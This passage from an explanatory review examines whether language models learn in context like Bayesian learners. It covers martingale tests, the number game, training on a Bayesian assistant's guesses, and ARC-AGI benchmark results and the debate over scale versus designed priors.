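- New tasks come from the same mixture as the training tasks. Wakayama and Suzuki allow the inputs to change, and show that this affects only the Bayes gap, but they do not cover a change in the tasks themselves.

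They acknowledge the first two as limitations, and their GPT-2 experiments suggest that the first may not matter much. The other two are more serious for language models. The proof shows that a transformer trained on suitable prompts can come close to Bayesian inference, a weaker claim than the title suggests.

### Predictions that drift

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests language models for the martingale property, which can be checked without knowing a model's prior. This property means that, if the order of the data is irrelevant, a Bayesian learner's prediction stays the same, on average, when it is given more data sampled from its own predictions.

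After seeing one head, a learner with a uniform prior on a coin's bias gives the next toss a 2/3 probability of heads. Suppose it imagines that toss before predicting the one after. With probability 2/3 it imagines a head and raises its probability of heads to 3/4, and with probability 1/3 it imagines a tail and lowers it to 1/2. The average is still 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. If the learner instead moved to 0.9 after an imagined head and still to 1/2 after an imagined tail, the average would be about 0.77, so it would have become more confident in heads without seeing any new data. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

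Falck and colleagues gave language models lists of coin tosses, lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve, and short statements about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. The models continued each list many times, and Falck and colleagues compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian model. The language models ranged from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4.

- After 50 coin tosses, most models stayed consistent over 25 further tosses, although GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. Over 100 further tosses, more of them drifted.
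- After 100 numbers from one of the bell curves, every model they compared except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted within the next 50.
- GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated on the statements about patients.

In a further test with coin tosses, GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen only a few tosses, which is the situation that matters most for few-shot learning.

A model can drift over a long continuation even if each single prediction is good. If it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, its chance of going wrong at least once is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. For this reason, Falck and colleagues relied mainly on short continuations.

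They conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian, but this is too strong, because the test assumes a learner that ignores order. A learner whose prior covers real documents might give some probability to a list of tosses following a pattern, or to a person having made it up and avoided long runs. It could then fail the test while following Bayes' rule exactly. The results do count against the more useful claim that language models treat the examples in a prompt as independent draws from one fixed task. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, similarly describes real models as passing such tests only partly and being sensitive to the order of examples.

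### The number game again

The number game can be used to compare language models and people with a model whose prior is explicit. Bazigaran and Sohn gave the language model o1-mini 255 sets of one to four examples and asked it about every number from 1 to 100, ten times each. They then measured how far its answers, and people's, were from those of a Bayesian model like Tenenbaum's. On a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (completely different answers), people averaged 0.36 and o1-mini averaged 0.56.

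The gap between o1-mini and people came mostly from sets with a single example. When the only example was 15, people gave some probability to nearby numbers and some to multiples of five, but o1-mini accepted little besides 15 itself. With four examples, o1-mini was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were.

Bazigaran and Sohn also fitted variants of the Bayesian model to both sets of answers. For o1-mini, the best fit was the variant that ignores the prior and chooses the set with the highest likelihood. Its distance was 0.42, compared with 0.49 for the full model with an adjusted balance between rules and intervals. For people, ignoring the prior more than doubled the distance, from 0.30 to 0.66. In Ellis's experiments, language models proposed sensible rules for the same game and a separate program weighed them, which produced human-like answers. The weakness of o1-mini may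 therefore be in weighing rules rather than in its knowledge of numbers.

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters generalised even less systematically. Newer models have replaced all four, and Bazigaran and Sohn recommended repeating the test on newer models. The test's prompts also encouraged immediate yes-or-no answers, which may have disadvantaged the models. The result is good evidence about language models of 2024, but it can't establish how those of late 2026 generalise from one number.

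### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian learner

More training might correct a language model that weighs evidence badly. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, a user can have a strong or weak preference in either direction, or no preference, which gives 624 possible users.

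With so few possibilities, a program called the Bayesian Assistant can apply Bayes' rule exactly, starting with equal probabilities for all the users. It chose the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. People improved from 39% to 47%, while the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 stayed at 37%. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor 30 rounds helped the models much.

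Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on conversations between the users and the Bayesian Assistant, so the models learned to reproduce its recommendations, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on conversations in which the assistant always recommended the right flight. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after the last round. The models had no training on hotels or shopping.

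| Task | Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 |
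| Web shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59 | 63 | 70 |
| Web shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 |

The improvement was already large after one round of flights, when the Bayesian-trained Gemma was right 57% of the time, one percentage point below the Bayesian Assistant.

Training on the Bayesian Assistant's educated guesses works better than training on correct answers, probably because the guesses are a less noisy target. After one round, the correct answer depends on user preferences that can't be determined from the conversation so far, whereas the Bayesian Assistant's guess depends only on information that is also in the model's input. With unlimited data, correct answers should work too, since PFNs learn Bayesian predictions from correct answers alone, but Qiu and colleagues used only ten conversations per user.

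The shopping results matter most for the choice of prior. Shoppers wanted real products with features such as "machine washable", and their possible preferences were too numerous and too hard to specify to write down a Bayesian model. Training the models on a small problem with an exact solution still improved their performance on the larger shopping task, though training directly on shopping data worked better.

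Qiu and colleagues also tested the models on choices made by 500 people. The original models did well after one interaction but still failed to improve with more. Qiu and colleagues attribute the good start to the models' built-in assumptions, such as that people like cheap flights. Those assumptions are useless for the simulated users, who are as likely to want an expensive flight as a cheap one. The 37% is therefore partly due to prior shift, because the models' prior was wrong for that artificial population. The Bayesian-trained models did better on the human choices than the Bayesian Assistant, whose strict rules work poorly when choices are inconsistent.

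A model can imitate a Bayesian learner's answers without reasoning the same way. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal activity of the trained Gemma models. The researchers found an estimate of the user's preferences in the middle layers that resembled the Bayesian posterior. They then altered this activity to represent a different belief, such as that the user likes low prices. The Bayesian-trained model usually changed its recommendation when the new belief required it, and scored 77% on a measure that counts necessary and unnecessary changes equally. The model trained on correct answers scored 52%, close to chance.

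The edit worked only when it covered many layers and many positions in the text, so the model doesn't store its belief in one place. Changing the order of the evidence didn't significantly affect the accuracy of either trained model, although it did affect the transformers that Xie and colleagues tested. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that Bayesian teaching gives a model usable beliefs without making it a genuine Bayesian decision maker. Most of the model's remaining errors seem to come from its beliefs, because calculating the best flight exactly from those beliefs improved its agreement with the Bayesian Assistant by only two percentage points.

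### Learning the rules of new puzzles

The hardest widely used tests of learning from a few examples are the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which the researcher François Chollet devised. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle without training, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the 2025 competition. The best entry solved 24% of the puzzles, at a computing cost of $0.20 each. According to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, the best commercial model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, solved 37.6% at $2.20 each.

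Scores were far higher a year later. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%. All the winning programs are open source and can run offline.

In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the solver must act in small interactive worlds without being told the rules or the goal. At first the best model scored 0.5%. The table shows two later OpenAI models, each tested both in ARC Prize's standard setup and with OpenAI's own adapter, which manages what the model keeps in its context. The costs are for a complete run.

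| Model | Standard setup | With OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% ($26,098) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI charges 20% less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A standard run with the same number of tokens would therefore cost no more than about $21,000, though the newer model may use more or fewer.

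An adapter raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 percentage points, and the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the increase to this test software. But the model's weights, and so whatever prior it had absorbed, were the same in both runs. Its failures in the standard setup therefore seem to come from handling long records of play, and don't show that the right rules were missing from its hypothesis space.

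Learning was also efficient in the number of moves it took. Research & Development World reports that, with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed, and 51.7% fewer on average. A system that tried actions at random would have needed far more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which once a leading model grasps how a world works, it plays about as efficiently as people do.

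The costs leave out training, which produces the prior. ARC Prize publishes practice puzzles, and developers can generate more. A model that has practised on many grid puzzles may need only three examples of a new one because it has learned what kinds of rule puzzle designers like. This would be legitimate learning from related tasks, as when BPL learned from other alphabets. But without a list of Astra's training data like the one Lake and colleagues could make of BPL's background characters, people outside OpenAI can't tell how much the model learned from the three examples and how much it already knew.

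### Whether scale can replace a designed prior

In several earlier systems, the designer's choices determined what the system could learn. The constellation model could not represent an outline, and BPL could not treat the crossbar of a 7 as optional. One response to the ARC results is that training on enough text and practice problems removes the need for such choices, because the resulting prior covers almost any task people are likely to set. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* gives the theoretical reason. A Bayesian predictor adapts to tasks from its training distribution with the fewest examples possible on average, so a model that approximates such a predictor over a very broad mixture of tasks should learn quickly across that whole range.

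The evidence for this has become much stronger. In eight months, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup rose from below 1% to at least 70%, on worlds whose rules the models had to discover. GPT-6.2 Astra did not need the kind of list of primitives and relations that Lake and colleagues gave BPL. The models' good first guesses about real travellers are also evidence, since the models had already learned useful expectations that the Bayesian Assistant's uniform prior lacked.

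Sceptics reply that if nobody can inspect a prior, its limits are unknown. In Tenenbaum's model, by contrast, anyone can check whether "contains the digit 6" is among the 5,083 hypotheses. Xie and colleagues built an artificial corpus partly because it is hard to find out whether real training data contains a given task. The theoretical guarantee also holds only on average, so errors on rare tasks can be large, as Li and Teng showed for approximations to Solomonoff's prior.

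An absorbed prior can also interfere with tasks that have only one right answer. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* analyses a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on. The coded text fully determines the answer, so the prior matters only if the model decodes imperfectly. Suppose the model's likelihood is 0.9 for the correct message and 0.1 for a similar wrong one, but the wrong message is 100 times more common in ordinary text. Bayes' rule then gives the correct message a probability of only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 100), or about 8%. The same model would decode common phrases well, so a test limited to them would miss the problem.

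The ARC results don't settle this disagreement. Research & Development World reports ARC Prize's caution that the worlds in ARC-AGI-3 are bounded and predictable, unlike open-ended tasks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of pure neural networks, calls the model impressive but says the key question is how robust its abilities are. He also points out that the model writes itself compact symbolic notes about each world's state and what each control does. These notes let people inspect some of the model's hypotheses about a particular world, but not the prior that made those hypotheses seem likely.

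The case for scale is now convincing for tasks that resemble those people write about, practise on or turn into benchmarks. For other tasks, it is a reasonable guess at best that scale will help, and a high score on one benchmark is limited evidence about other kinds of problem. Someone with an unusual task has to test the model on cases with known answers, but a person with only one example needs it to show the model the task and has none left for testing.
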